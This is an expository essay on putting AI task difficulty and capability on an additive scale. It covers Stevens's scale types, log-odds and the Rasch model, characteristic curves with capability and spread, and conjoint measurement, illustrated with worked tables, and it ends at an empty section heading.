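# Measuring task difficulty and AI capability on one additive scale

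## What an additive unit of difficulty is

In the study of tests, difficulty is a number that expresses how demanding a task is. An additive unit of difficulty represents the same amount everywhere on the scale. The step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8, so steps can be added and compared. In 1926, the psychologist Edward Thorndike complained that intelligence tests came with no explanation of what arithmetic could properly be done with their results. He asked for a scale on which zero would mean none of the ability and 1, 2, 3, 4 would stand for "amounts increasing by a constant difference", as Wright and Stone recall in *Best Test Design* (1979), a handbook on constructing tests. People who evaluate AI models now want such a unit too. Developers report the percentage of tasks a model solves on a benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule), and readers want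 to know how much more capable the new model is than the old one.

Percentage scores alone don't show which of two models improved more. Suppose one model goes from 40% to 50% on a benchmark and another goes from 85% to 95%. Both solve ten more tasks per hundred, but the first eliminated a sixth of its failures (from 60 to 50 per hundred) and the second eliminated two thirds (from 15 to 5). If the tasks the second model newly solved are close variants of ones it could already do, it may have barely improved at all. Single scores are also ambiguous. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) notes that a system with 80% is probably better than one with 50%, but both may be poor if the tasks were trivial, and two systems with 99% may differ a good deal if the test has nothing hard enough to separate them.

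### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and at the end its members still disagreed about as much as when they started. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed classifying scales by how all their numbers can be changed at once and still serve their purpose.

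On an ordinal scale, one can apply any increasing function. The hardness scale for minerals is the standard case: what matters is that a higher-numbered mineral is harder than a lower-numbered one, and squaring all the numbers would do no harm. On an interval scale, one can replace each value x only by ax + b, with a positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way, since the Fahrenheit reading is 9/5 of the Celsius reading plus 32. On a ratio scale only multiplication is left, x to ax, because zero now means none of the quantity and nobody is free to move it. Kelvins form a ratio scale, and so do metres and seconds. (Stevens also had a nominal scale, for numbers that serve as bare labels, like those on football shirts. It plays no part here.)

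A statement is meaningful on a scale if it stays true, or stays false, under every transformation that the scale permits. Saying that a 90 °F day is twice as hot as a 45 °F day is not meaningful in this sense, because the same temperatures in Celsius are 32.2° and 7.2°, a ratio of about four and a half. Statements that two temperature differences are equal are meaningful. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and in Fahrenheit both are 18 degrees.

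Ordinary claims about AI models sort themselves the same way:

| Scale | What one may do to the numbers | Temperature | Claims about AI that need at least this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | "hotter than" | "Model B is better than model A" |
| Interval | ax + b, with a above zero | "rose by as much as yesterday" | "This release was a bigger step than the last"; "progress is speeding up" |
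| Ratio | ax, with a above zero | "twice as hot", in kelvins | "twice as capable"; "capability grows by a tenth each year" |

Most of the public argument concerns the middle row, whose requirements are easy to underestimate. If three models released a year apart have capability numbers 1, 2 and 4, the second step is twice the first, so progress seems to be accelerating. Taking logarithms to base 2 changes the numbers to 0, 1 and 2, which show steady progress. Replacing each original x with −1/x gives −1, −0.5 and −0.25, which show a slowdown. All three sets put the models in the same order. If order is the only information the original numbers carry, all three sets are equally faithful and the question of whether progress is accelerating has no answer.

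Averages have the same weakness. Stevens pointed out that means and standard deviations presuppose equal intervals, so on an ordinal scale they are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal. He did not want to outlaw them, since researchers who use them on ordinal scales often get useful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions. This matters in education, where officials judge schools by their pupils' gains. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) notes that a count of right answers is not an interval scale when the questions differ in difficulty, and that the truth of conclusions about who gained most then depends on arbitrary choices of scaling. The same problem affects benchmarks for AI models, which nearly always mix easy and hard tasks.

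Few scale types lie between one that only gives order and one that has equal intervals. Narens and Luce (1986) report that, for measurement onto the real numbers, only three scale types have a rich but not excessive set of symmetries (ways of shifting the whole structure onto itself): ratio, interval, and one type between those two.

### Equal differences and amounts that combine

"Additive" has two senses, and discussions of difficulty tend to mix them up. In the sense used so far, a difference of a given size means the same thing anywhere on the scale. The other sense is that amounts can be combined by adding them. For example, a two-metre rod and a three-metre rod laid end to end are five metres long. Weights in a pan and electrical resistors in series also add in this way.

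A degree is the same difference anywhere on the temperature scale, but combining two pots of water at 30° does not make one pot at 60°. Difficulty seems to work the same way. If a model succeeds at each of two equally difficult tasks half the time, independently, it will complete both a quarter of the time. That is no reason to think the combined task is twice as difficult, and "twice as difficult" has no meaning on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Working times do add, since a one-hour task followed by another takes two hours. But this does not establish whether going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task increases difficulty as much as going from a ten-hour task to an eleven-hour task.

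The physicist Norman Campbell, who sat on the British committee, held that fundamental measurement requires a way of combining the things measured, and that sensations can't be measured this way because nobody can lay them end to end. Stevens replied that physical addition is overemphasized, since with three suitable balances one could make a whole set of standard weights without ever putting two weights in the same pan. A later school, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, agreed with Campbell that numbers must reflect observable structure, but denied that the structure has to be combination. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that one can build additive scales for two attributes from their joint effect alone. For example, if the way a gas's volume varies with temperature and pressure satisfies certain conditions of order, one can construct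 scales for temperature and pressure with no prior means of measuring volume. This result is important for whether response data can establish an interval scale, because success on a task is also a joint effect of the task's difficulty and the capability of whoever attempts it.

Not everyone accepts that psychologists are justified in using such scales. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, separates the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of devising ways to measure it. He argues that Stevens's broad definition of measurement, as assigning numerals by rule, gave psychologists an excuse to skip the scientific task. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a survey of the work that followed the British debate, concedes that the classical models of physical measurement mostly fit psychological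 phenomena poorly, but denies that this makes sound psychological measurement impossible. That seems right, but someone still has to show that difficulty in particular is quantitative.

Another worry is that equal intervals are partly a matter of choice even in physics. Ernst Mach observed that different thermometer fluids do not expand in proportion to one another, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal steps on another. He thought there was no fact about which fluid expands uniformly until people chose a standard.

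### Why percentages make a poor ruler

A success rate must fall between 0% and 100%, but tasks can get harder with no obvious limit, so percentages bunch up at the extremes. A model that solves every task on a benchmark may be just able to solve the hardest one or able to solve far harder ones, and a score of 0% is ambiguous in the same way. Wright and Stone say only that a person with a perfect score is substantially above the level of the test; finding out how far above requires a harder test.

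Even between a test's floor and ceiling, the same difference in ability can produce a different gap in scores, depending on the difficulty of the questions. Wright and Stone imagine two people whose abilities stay a fixed distance apart, and give them five tests of eight questions each. If all the questions fall between the two people in difficulty, the expected scores are 0 and 8. If all are too easy for both, or all too hard, the scores are equal. If half are too easy for both and half too hard, the expected score is 4 each. If the questions are spread evenly across the range, the expected scores are 4 and 6. Wright and Stone conclude that scores usually put people in roughly the right order but never get the spacing right.

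### Log-odds

The standard way to remove the floor and the ceiling is to replace the success rate with its log-odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so they are 1 at a success rate of 50%, about 2.7 at 73%, and about 7.4 at 88%. Each step between these success rates multiplies the odds by e, roughly 2.718. The natural logarithm turns equal multiplications into equal additions, so the log-odds at the three rates are 0, 1 and 2, measured in units called logits. Log-odds of 3, 4 and 5 logits correspond to success rates of about 95%, 98% and 99.3%. The scale has no endpoints because 0% and 100% correspond to minus and plus infinity.

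*Log-Odds in Sherwood Forest* gives an example with archers. Robin Hood's odds of hitting the target are five times Will Scarlet's, and Will's are twice Friar Tuck's. These ratios multiply, so Robin's odds are ten times Tuck's. In logits the two gaps are 1.6 and 0.7, and they add up to 2.3.

Wright, in *Thinking with Raw Scores*, finds that ten raw-score points near 100% cover five times the range of ability that ten points cover around 50%. In one real data set analysed in *Raw Score Nonlinearity Obscures Growth*, a gain of four logits between two observations corresponded to anything from 10 to 45 raw-score points, depending on the starting score.

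In log-odds, the model that went from 40% to 50% gained 0.41 logits and the one that went from 85% to 95% gained 1.21, three times as much. This answers the opening question only if every task on the benchmark is equally difficult and equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in capability. Taking a logarithm cannot guarantee the second condition, because cubing all the log-odds would keep the models in the same order but change the relative sizes of their gains.

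### The characteristic curve

When tasks differ in difficulty, one has to plot an agent's success rate against difficulty instead of averaging over all the tasks. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) uses this plot, called the agent's characteristic curve, for humans, other animals and machines. The curve normally starts high and falls as difficulty increases. The agent's capability is how far along the difficulty axis the curve stays high, measured either as the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time or as the area under the curve. Both measures are in units of difficulty.

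The curve does not always fall, and a flat curve can show that the chosen measure of difficulty is a poor one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which ten rats had to tell a new scent from scents they had already met, with up to 72 scents in a session. They took the number of scents to remember as the difficulty and found that most of the rats had nearly flat curves. Those rats' success hardly depended on the number of scents, so that number was a poor measure of what they found hard.

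The Rasch model, the simplest statistical model of test results, joins the curve to the log-odds in one line:

log-odds of success = capability − difficulty

The model subtracts difficulty from capability, so both have to be on the same scale. In Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), an agent of ability 4 has an even chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 4. Under the model, the same agent succeeds at 88% of tasks of difficulty 2 and 12% of tasks of difficulty 6. It would score 69% on a benchmark split evenly between difficulties 2 and 4, and 31% on one split evenly between 4 and 6, but its capability is 4 on both. This meets Burden's requirement that a capability measure should not change when the mix of difficulties does.

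Whether going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark is a larger gain in capability than going from 85% to 95% depends on how the difficulties of its tasks are distributed. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly over 20 logits of difficulty. Under the same model, the first gain takes 2.0 logits of capability and the second takes 2.4, so they are nearly equal. On a benchmark of equally difficult tasks, the second gain is three times the first. If there is instead a wide gap in difficulty just above the easiest 45% of tasks, the AI model that went from 40% to 50% had to cross that gap and may well have gained more.

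Even when the model fits, the scale has two limits. First, the prediction depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty. As Briggs notes in *The Rasch Model Paradigm*, a capability of 2.0 against a difficulty of 0.5 is indistinguishable from 3.5 against 2.0. The zero is therefore arbitrary, the scale is at best an interval scale, and "twice as capable" has no meaning on it, although "twice the odds of success on every task" does mean a gain of 0.69 logits. Second, a logit on one test may not match a logit on another. *The Length of a Logit* explains that every logit has the same length in log-odds but does not necessarily represent the same amount of what the tests measure. Winsteps' *Logit and Probit*, a guide for users of Rasch software, compares this to Fahrenheit and Celsius readings, which must be converted before they can be compared.

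All of this requires a number for each task's difficulty, and stretching any part of the difficulty scale also stretches the capabilities measured on it. One way to get the number is to estimate difficulties and capabilities together from a table of which people or AI models solved which tasks. Another is to use the share of people who succeed. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines levels of difficulty so that each level up divides the fraction of the world's population who would succeed by a constant factor, and calls the result a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. A third way is to use the time people need, as when evaluators rate a programming task by the hours a software engineer spends on it. Sometimes difficulty can also be computed from the task itself, without test-takers. For puzzles that ask for the missing letter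 in a series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used a measure based on the length and running time of the shortest, fastest program that generates the series.

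## How capability and spread take their unit from difficulty

An agent's characteristic curve gives both its capability and what Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call its spread, which is how gradually success falls off as tasks get harder. Both numbers can be calculated directly from the plotted points, without fitting a statistical model. They are in the same unit as the difficulties, so any defect in that unit affects both numbers.

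### From a curve to two numbers

Let ψ(h) be the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, with difficulties starting at zero. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The area is made up of thin vertical strips, each as tall as the success rate and as wide as a small step in difficulty. A success rate is a proportion and has no unit, so the area of each strip has the same unit as difficulty. If difficulty is measured in minutes of human working time, capability is in minutes too.

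An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond has a capability of 4. So does an agent that solves half of everything up to difficulty 8. Telling them apart takes a second quantity, the first moment, in which each strip counts in proportion to its difficulty:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Spread and generality follow from it:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), generality = 1/S

M is a difficulty multiplied by an area, so it is in squared units of difficulty, like Ψ². Taking the square root puts spread in units of difficulty, and generality is in inverse units of difficulty.

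Subtracting Ψ² from 2M makes the spread zero for a step curve. For the agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4, M is 4²/2 = 8, so 2M and Ψ² are both 16. Any other curve with the same area has some of its successes at higher difficulties, which makes M larger and the spread positive. An agent with a constant success rate c up to difficulty q has Ψ = cq and M = cq²/2, which gives S = q√(c(1−c)). The agent that solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 8 therefore has a spread of 4. The spread is largest for an agent that fails all the easy tasks and solves all the hard ones up to the limit q.

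Failures on easy tasks raise the spread most. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a set of working notes that already contains these formulas, applies them to the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship, taking each opponent's final score as the difficulty of beating it. Zappa finished first, winning every game except one, a draw with the program that finished last. It had the highest capability, 10.12, but a generality of only 0.28. Another program, Junior, had a capability of 7.00 and a generality of 1.10.

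The letter-series puzzles gave a similar result. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached capabilities between 11 and 12, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found them less general than most of the 48 humans who took the test. The programs solved some difficult series that followed such progressions but missed simple ones with a different kind of pattern.

### The difficulty at which an agent starts to fail

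When the success rate only falls as difficulty rises, capability and spread have a more familiar meaning. The tasks can be pictured as many ladders, each running from easy to hard. On each ladder, the agent succeeds up to some breaking point and fails every task above it. The success rate at difficulty h is then the share of ladders on which the agent still succeeds at h.

If there are only two ladders, with breaking points at 2 and 6, the agent solves everything up to 2, half of everything between 2 and 6, and nothing above 6. The area Ψ is 2 + 2 = 4, which is the mean of the two breaking points. The moment M is 10, so the spread S is √(20 − 16) = 2, which is their standard deviation. Area and spread equal the mean and standard deviation of the breaking points for any falling curve. A ladder that breaks at T adds T to the area and T²/2 to the moment, so after averaging over ladders, Ψ is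 the mean of T and 2M is the mean of T². The variance of T is therefore 2M − Ψ², and S is its square root.

For a logistic curve, ψ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(a(h−b))), the standard deviation of the breaking points is π/(a√3), or about 1.81/a. The formula assumes that b, the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time, is far enough above zero for the curve to start close to 100%. One of the simulated agents in Hernández-Orallo's notes follows a logistic curve and has a spread of 1.82, close to the 1.81 expected for a slope of 1. Hernández-Orallo also proves that for a curve based on the normal distribution, the spread equals that distribution's standard deviation.

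The Rasch model assumes that every agent has a slope of 1. If that is true, all agents have the same spread of 1.81 logits and can differ only in capability. Measuring spread separately for each agent is useful only to the extent that this assumption is wrong.

A wide spread can mean that an agent is unreliable or that it is specialised. An agent with a 50% success rate at every difficulty may solve each task on half its attempts, or it may always solve half the tasks at each difficulty and never the rest. The curve is the same in both cases. Hernández-Orallo's notes distinguish them by counting a task as solved only if the agent's expected success on it exceeds a threshold, such as 70%. The specialised agent's curve then stays the same, while the unreliable agent's curve drops to zero.

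### Other definitions of generality

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) explains why a simpler definition, which calls an agent general if its scores vary little from task to task, fails. An agent that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks has a lower variance than one that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6, although the second set of scores is just the first one doubled. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the variance is p(1−p), where p is the share of tasks passed, so every agent that passes half the tasks has a variance of 0.25, whichever half it passes.

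Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo started with the inverse of this variance, which they called regularity, and then took difficulty into account. They point out that nobody would call a calculator general if it could multiply only even numbers, but an ordinary pocket calculator counts as general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for it. They meant their version of generality to be the agent's counterpart to a task's discrimination, the slope that measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. But they took their difficulties from the results of a particular group of AI systems, and they warn that all their indicators may change with the group. One agent's area and spread can be calculated without other agents, provided the difficulties come from somewhere else.

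Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators of language models should stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality. They adopt the characteristic curve and define generality as 1/S, citing the 2021 work. Their formula for spread is a different one, though:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty L and nothing beyond, the formula gives S = √(L³/12) instead of zero. S rises from 2.3 at L = 4 to 6.5 at L = 8, so the agent would be rated less general just because it became more capable. The unit is also wrong, because the square root of a cubed difficulty is not a difficulty. Dividing the integral by the area under the curve would fix the unit, but the agent's spread would still be L/√12 instead of zero.

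Dhar and colleagues also define generality as average performance across tasks. This second definition is hard to reconcile with their argument for using the curve, which is that two models with equal averages may fail on quite different tasks.

### Moving the zero

Many difficulty scales have an arbitrary zero, as the Rasch scale does. Suppose someone adds k to every difficulty, and the agent succeeds at everything in the new stretch between 0 and k. The area grows by a block of height 1 and width k, so capability becomes Ψ + k. The new moment is M + kΨ + k²/2. Putting both into the formula for spread gives

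2M + 2kΨ + k² − (Ψ + k)² = 2M − Ψ²

so the spread has not changed. Two of the simulated agents in Hernández-Orallo's notes have nearly the same curve, one of them shifted 4 units to the right. Their capabilities are 10.50 and 14.51, and both have a spread of 0.25.

Changing the size of the unit is just as harmless, because if every difficulty doubles, capability and spread double too. An interval scale is therefore enough for comparing differences in capability. Ratios of capability need a true zero, but ratios of spread don't. Similarly, if one series of temperatures has twice the standard deviation of another in Celsius, it also does in Fahrenheit.

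All this holds only if the agent succeeds at every very easy task. Take an agent that solves half of everything up to difficulty 9, so that its capability and spread are both 4.5. If the scale is extended one unit further down and the agent solves only half of the added tasks, both numbers become 5. Capability has moved by half the shift, and the spread has moved too. Most of the rats in the scent experiment had nearly flat curves, so they come close to this case.

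### Stretching the axis

Stretching the difficulty scale causes more problems than shifting it. Agent A solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none above it. Agent B solves half the tasks up to difficulty 9 and none above it. If we replace every difficulty with its square root, or with its square, the tasks stay in the same order and each agent still solves exactly the same tasks.

| Difficulty scale | Capability of A | Capability of B | Leader |
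|---|---|---|---|
| h² | 16 | 40.5 | B, by 24.5 |
| h | 4 | 4.5 | B, by 0.5 |
| √h | 2 | 1.5 | A, by 0.5 |

The lead changes with the scale because the area gives equal weight to equal lengths of the axis. On the original scale, the tasks A can solve take up 4/9 of the range from 0 to 9, which is less than the half that B solves. On the square-root scale, they take up 2/3 of the range. Someone who knows only the order of the tasks has no reason to prefer either scale, so they cannot say which agent is more capable in this sense.

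If one agent's success rate is at least as high as another's at every difficulty, and higher over some range, the area under its curve is larger on every scale. When the curves cross, however, the comparison can depend on the scale, because stretching the part of the axis where one agent is ahead favours that agent.

Rescaling difficulty can also reverse which of two agents has the smaller spread. Suppose agent C solves every task up to difficulty 1 and half the tasks at each difficulty from 1 to 4, while agent D solves every task up to 16 and half the tasks at each difficulty from 16 to 20. Their spreads are 1.5 and 2, so C is more general. On the square-root scale, their spreads are 0.5 and 0.24, so D is more general. Only a spread of zero is unaffected by rescaling, because a sharp cut-off remains sharp.

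Capability could instead be defined as the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is a single point on the axis, so stretching the axis cannot change which of two agents is ahead, although it still changes by how much. However, this measure uses very little of the curve. If B solved 51% of tasks at every difficulty up to 9, its capability would be 9. If it solved 49%, it would never reach one half, and its capability would have to count as zero. The area under the curve would fall only from 4.59 to 4.41.

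The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, written independently of this work, raises the same problem for benchmark scores, which may be "a funhouse-mirror transformation" of the capability people care about. Replacing the score with an area on a difficulty scale helps only if the difficulty scale is not similarly distorted.

The essay's examples also raise a doubt about the vertical axis. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may come from eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors, while for scientific breakthroughs even a low success rate would be transformative. The area gives a rise from 0% to 10% at some difficulty the same weight as a rise from 90% to 100%, which is a choice even if a success rate has no unit.

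### The iris test

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues saw the leading classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, change in real data when they switched from one measure of difficulty to another. They used the iris data set, a standard machine-learning exercise in which a classifier assigns each of 150 flowers to one of three species from the length and width of its petals and sepals. The data came from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Hernández-Orallo's code for the study lists 473 classifiers, and the published analysis dropped those with an accuracy below 0.35, leaving 419.

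The first measure of a flower's difficulty was the proportion of its ten most similar flowers that belong to a different species. The second was the number of branchings a decision tree needs to classify it. (A decision tree sorts cases by asking one question after another, so a flower that is hard to tell from its neighbours ends up deeper in the tree.)

| Measure of difficulty | Most capable classifier | Most general classifier |
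|---|---|---|
| Similar flowers of another species | a neural network (capability 0.797, spread 0.194) | a decision tree with a simple probabilistic rule at its ends (0.525, 0.113) |
| Depth in a decision tree | a linear discriminant (4.80, 0.379) | a support vector machine (4.65, 0.368) |

Only the difficulties assigned to the flowers had changed, while the predictions stayed the same. A linear discriminant, which separates the species with straight boundaries and is among the oldest methods in the field, came out ahead of every neural network on the second measure. More capable classifiers tended to be less general on the first measure (a correlation of −0.32) but slightly more general on the second (0.11). These correlations use a normalised version of generality, which runs from −1 to +1 and is zero for a constant success rate.

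This is weaker evidence about units than the example of A and B. The two measures need not put the flowers in the same order, so the top classifier may have changed because the order changed, the spacing changed, or both. A flower with an unusual difficulty can also affect the result a lot, because a stretch of the axis with two flowers in it has the same weight as an equally long stretch with fifty. The test does show that which classifier is most capable depends on the difficulty measure as well as on the classifiers and the flowers.

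### How far the tasks reach

The area under the curve can depend on the range of difficulties in the test. However, Burden and Hernandez Orallo point out in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* that adding any number of extremely hard tasks that the agent fails does not change its capability, since a success rate of zero adds no area. Each added task would lower the agent's average score. This holds for capability only if the curve has already come down to zero. If an agent solves every task, the area has a ceiling, just as a percentage score does.

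Guessing is a more awkward problem because it makes capability and spread depend on where the test stops. Suppose an agent knows everything up to difficulty 4 and guesses after that, on questions with four options. It will be right a quarter of the time on the harder questions, however hard they get. If the test stops at difficulty 12, the agent's capability is 6 and its spread is 3.5. If the test goes on to 20, they are 8 and 6.9, although the agent knows no more than before. With no upper limit, both numbers would grow forever. Hernández-Orallo's notes therefore require a finite area, and suggest either setting a maximum difficulty or requiring a level of success that guessing cannot reach. A threshold of 70% would give this agent a capability of 4 and a spread of zero.

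Part of the area at the easy end is often assumed. The notes give the average human a capability of 9.86 on a set of letter series, assuming that people solve everything below difficulty 7 and nothing above 14. Seven of the 9.86 units therefore come from the assumption, and the other 2.86 come from the results. If people really do solve all the easier series, subtracting one person's capability from another's cancels those seven units, and they do not affect the spread. But they would invalidate any claim that one person is twice as capable as another.

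The same applies to a set of 23 mazes that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave to 496 people. The difficulties ran from 8.88 to 19.41. About 13% of the participants did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones, so one can't assume that they would succeed on mazes below 8.88, which nobody attempted.

A narrow range of difficulties can also create patterns in the results. In a comparison of humans, macaques and six neural networks on recognising distorted images, capability and normalised generality had a correlation of 0.92. The researchers suspected that this might be an artefact of the experiment, partly because it covered only a small range of difficulties. In general, they recommend including some tasks that every agent can do and some that none can.

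Normalising removes the unit, so tests with different difficulty scales can be compared, but it makes the dependence on range worse. It compares an agent's spread with the spread of a constant curve that has the same area and covers the whole range of the test. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 9 has a normalised generality of zero if the test stops at 9. If the test continues to difficulty 18 and the agent fails all the added tasks, its normalised generality becomes clearly positive, although its capability and spread are still 4.5.

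### What the construction asks of difficulty

These formulas give a result whether or not the difficulties have an additive unit. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues require a real number for each task's difficulty and a finite area under the curve. Dhar and colleagues require difficulty to rise with the resources a task needs, which determines the order of the tasks but not the spacing between them. One could use the ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on as difficulties and still calculate capability and spread to two decimal places.

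Hernández-Orallo acknowledges in his notes that the area changes if one takes logarithms of the difficulties, and says that capability means more when the axis has "an additive unit". He proposes calling such a unit the bint, short for "basic intelligence unit". He later identifies it with the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find a solution, using a measure of difficulty called Levin complexity, so that each additional bint doubles the number of steps.

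This defines the bint but doesn't explain why each doubling should count as an equal step. Suppose one agent solves every task up to 10 bints and another solves half the tasks at each difficulty up to 16 bints. Measured in bints, the first agent has the higher capability, 10 compared with 8. Measured in computational steps, the agents' limits are about 1,000 and 65,000, so the second has the higher capability, about 33,000 compared with 1,000. Tasks have the same order on both scales, so choosing between the scales requires further evidence about which differences in difficulty are equal.

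## Can response data show that difficulty is additive?

Responses to tasks can provide evidence about which steps in difficulty are equal. Luce and Tukey's theory of additive conjoint measurement applies to a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task and a success rate in each cell. The theory uses only the order of the success rates. If that order meets certain conditions, one can assign a capability to each agent and a difficulty to each task so that capability minus difficulty ranks the cells in the same order as their success rates.

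### Single and double cancellation

Single cancellation requires any two agents to rank in the same order on every task, and any two tasks to rank in the same order for every agent. For example, a model that beats another on easy tasks must not lose to it on hard ones. When single cancellation holds, one can order the table's rows and columns so that success rates never fall from left to right or from top to bottom.

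That only puts the agents and the tasks in order. Double cancellation compares gaps between agents with gaps between tasks. Take agents a, b and c, from weakest to strongest, and tasks x, y and z, from hardest to easiest. Suppose a does at least as well on y as b does on x, so the move from x to y makes up for a's deficit against b. Suppose also that b does at least as well on z as c does on y, so the move from y to z makes up for b's deficit against c. If the scale is additive, the move from x to z must make up for both deficits together, and a must do at least as well on z as c does on x. With each letter standing for a capability or a difficulty, the two suppositions are:

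a − y ≥ b − x

b − z ≥ c − y

Adding them and cancelling b and y, which appear on both sides, leaves a − z ≥ c − x.

Here is a table that fails:

| Agent | Hard task (x) | Medium task (y) | Easy task (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| b | 45% | 55% | 70% |
| c | 62% | 65% | 80% |

Every row and column is in order, but no capabilities and difficulties can reproduce the order of all the percentages by subtraction. Agent a's 50% on the medium task is higher than b's 45% on the hard one, and b's 70% on the easy task is higher than c's 65% on the medium one. If scores rose with capability minus difficulty, these two comparisons would imply that a scores higher on the easy task than c does on the hard one. But a scores 60% and c scores 62%. Converting the percentages to log-odds, or to anything else that keeps them in order, does not remove the conflict.

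The failure depends entirely on a gap of two percentage points. If the attempts were independent, each of the two cells would need about 4,800 of them for the gap to reach two standard errors.

If c had solved the hard task 58% of the time, the table would pass, but it would still leave the spacing largely undetermined. Capabilities of 0, 1 and 2.2 with difficulties of 3, 1.9 and 0 put all nine cells in the right order, and so do capabilities of 0, 1 and 10 with difficulties of 11.5, 9.5 and 0. The step from b to c is 1.2 times the step from a to b in the first solution and nine times in the second. More agents and tasks add comparisons that narrow the range of possible spacings.

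In the full theory, two more conditions fix the spacing completely. Any gap between agents must have a matching gap between tasks, and no gap may be infinitely larger than another. Capability and difficulty then lie on interval scales with a common unit. A finite table can't be used to check these two conditions directly, but larger tables allow further cancellation conditions that test them indirectly. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, point out that a table can pass both single and double cancellation and still not be additive.

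### What the Rasch model adds

Conjoint measurement leaves open which transformation of the success rates makes them additive. The Rasch model is stricter because it specifies log-odds, so the gap between two agents must be the same number of logits on every task. The amended table passes double cancellation but does not fit the Rasch model exactly, because b leads a by 0.20 logits on the hard and medium tasks but by 0.44 on the easy one.

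The Rasch model allows two agents to be compared regardless of which tasks they attempted. Georg Rasch, the Danish statistician who devised it, called this property "specific objectivity". Suppose two agents are one logit apart, and we count only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. When the tasks' difficulty equals the weaker agent's capability, the stronger agent solves 73% of them and the weaker solves 50%. The stronger agent is the only one to succeed on 37% of the tasks, and the weaker on 13%, a ratio of 2.7. On tasks four logits harder, the agents solve 4.7% and 1.8%, and each is the only one to succeed on 4.7% and 1.7% respectively. The ratio is again 2.7, which is e raised to the gap of one logit. Harder tasks provide less evidence about the gap, however, because both agents fail most of them.

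Chess ratings work the same way. In the Bradley-Terry model, a player of strength A beats a player of strength B with probability A/(A + B). An Elo rating is a logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One logit is therefore about 174 Elo points. If solving a task counts as beating it, the Rasch model is the Bradley-Terry model for matches between agents and tasks. *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling* credits David Andrich with showing in 1978 that Louis Thurstone's older model of paired comparisons becomes formally equivalent to Rasch's when a logistic curve replaces the normal curve.

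Elo ratings have an additive unit only if the odds between players multiply. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, A's odds against C must be 6 to 1. A player whose style gives A particular trouble would break this pattern. This is harder to check for tasks, because we can compare two tasks only through the agents that attempted both.

Benjamin Wright, one of the Rasch model's main advocates, tried to meet Campbell's demand for a way to physically combine the things being measured. Wright (1988), in *Rasch Model derived from Campbell Concatenation*, pairs two tasks and counts only the occasions when a person solves both or fails both. The log-odds of solving both are then the sum of the log-odds for each task. For example, someone who solves each of two tasks 73% of the time solves both 53% of the time and fails both 7% of the time. The odds of solving both rather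 than failing both are 7.4 to 1, or two logits, one from each task. This gives adding logits a concrete meaning, but the procedure discards occasions with one success and one failure, which are 39% of the total in this example. It also shows how difficulties would add if the Rasch model were true, but doesn't test whether the model is true.

### Differences or ratios

Even perfect agreement with the Rasch model leaves a choice. Let A be e raised to an agent's capability and D be e raised to a task's difficulty. The model then becomes

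probability of success = A/(A + D)

and predicts exactly the same success rates. The odds of success are now A divided by D, so ratios do the work that differences did before.

If yearly releases have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 logits, progress is steady on the additive scale. Exponentiating those values puts them on a multiplicative scale at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, where progress accelerates. Response data cannot decide between the two scales, because both give every response the same probability. Conjoint measurement can establish that an additive representation exists, but it has the same limit, because exponentiating any additive representation gives an equivalent multiplicative one.

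One practical reason to prefer logits is that one more logit of capability multiplies the odds by 2.7 for every task and agent. One more unit of A doubles the odds for an agent that starts at 1 but raises them by only a tenth for an agent that starts at 10. People who want equal steps to multiply the odds by the same factor should therefore use logits, but that is a choice about what "equal" means.

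Researchers who use logits have also chosen the logistic curve. Perline and colleagues note that the cumulative normal curve gives an additive model too. The success rates 50%, 88%, 98.2% and 99.75% are two logits apart at each step. On the normal curve's scale, the steps are 1.18, 0.92 and 0.71, so the last is 60% as long as the first. The two models can't both be exactly right, but they differ most at success rates close to 0% or 100%, where it takes a great many attempts to tell them apart.

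### Tasks with different slopes

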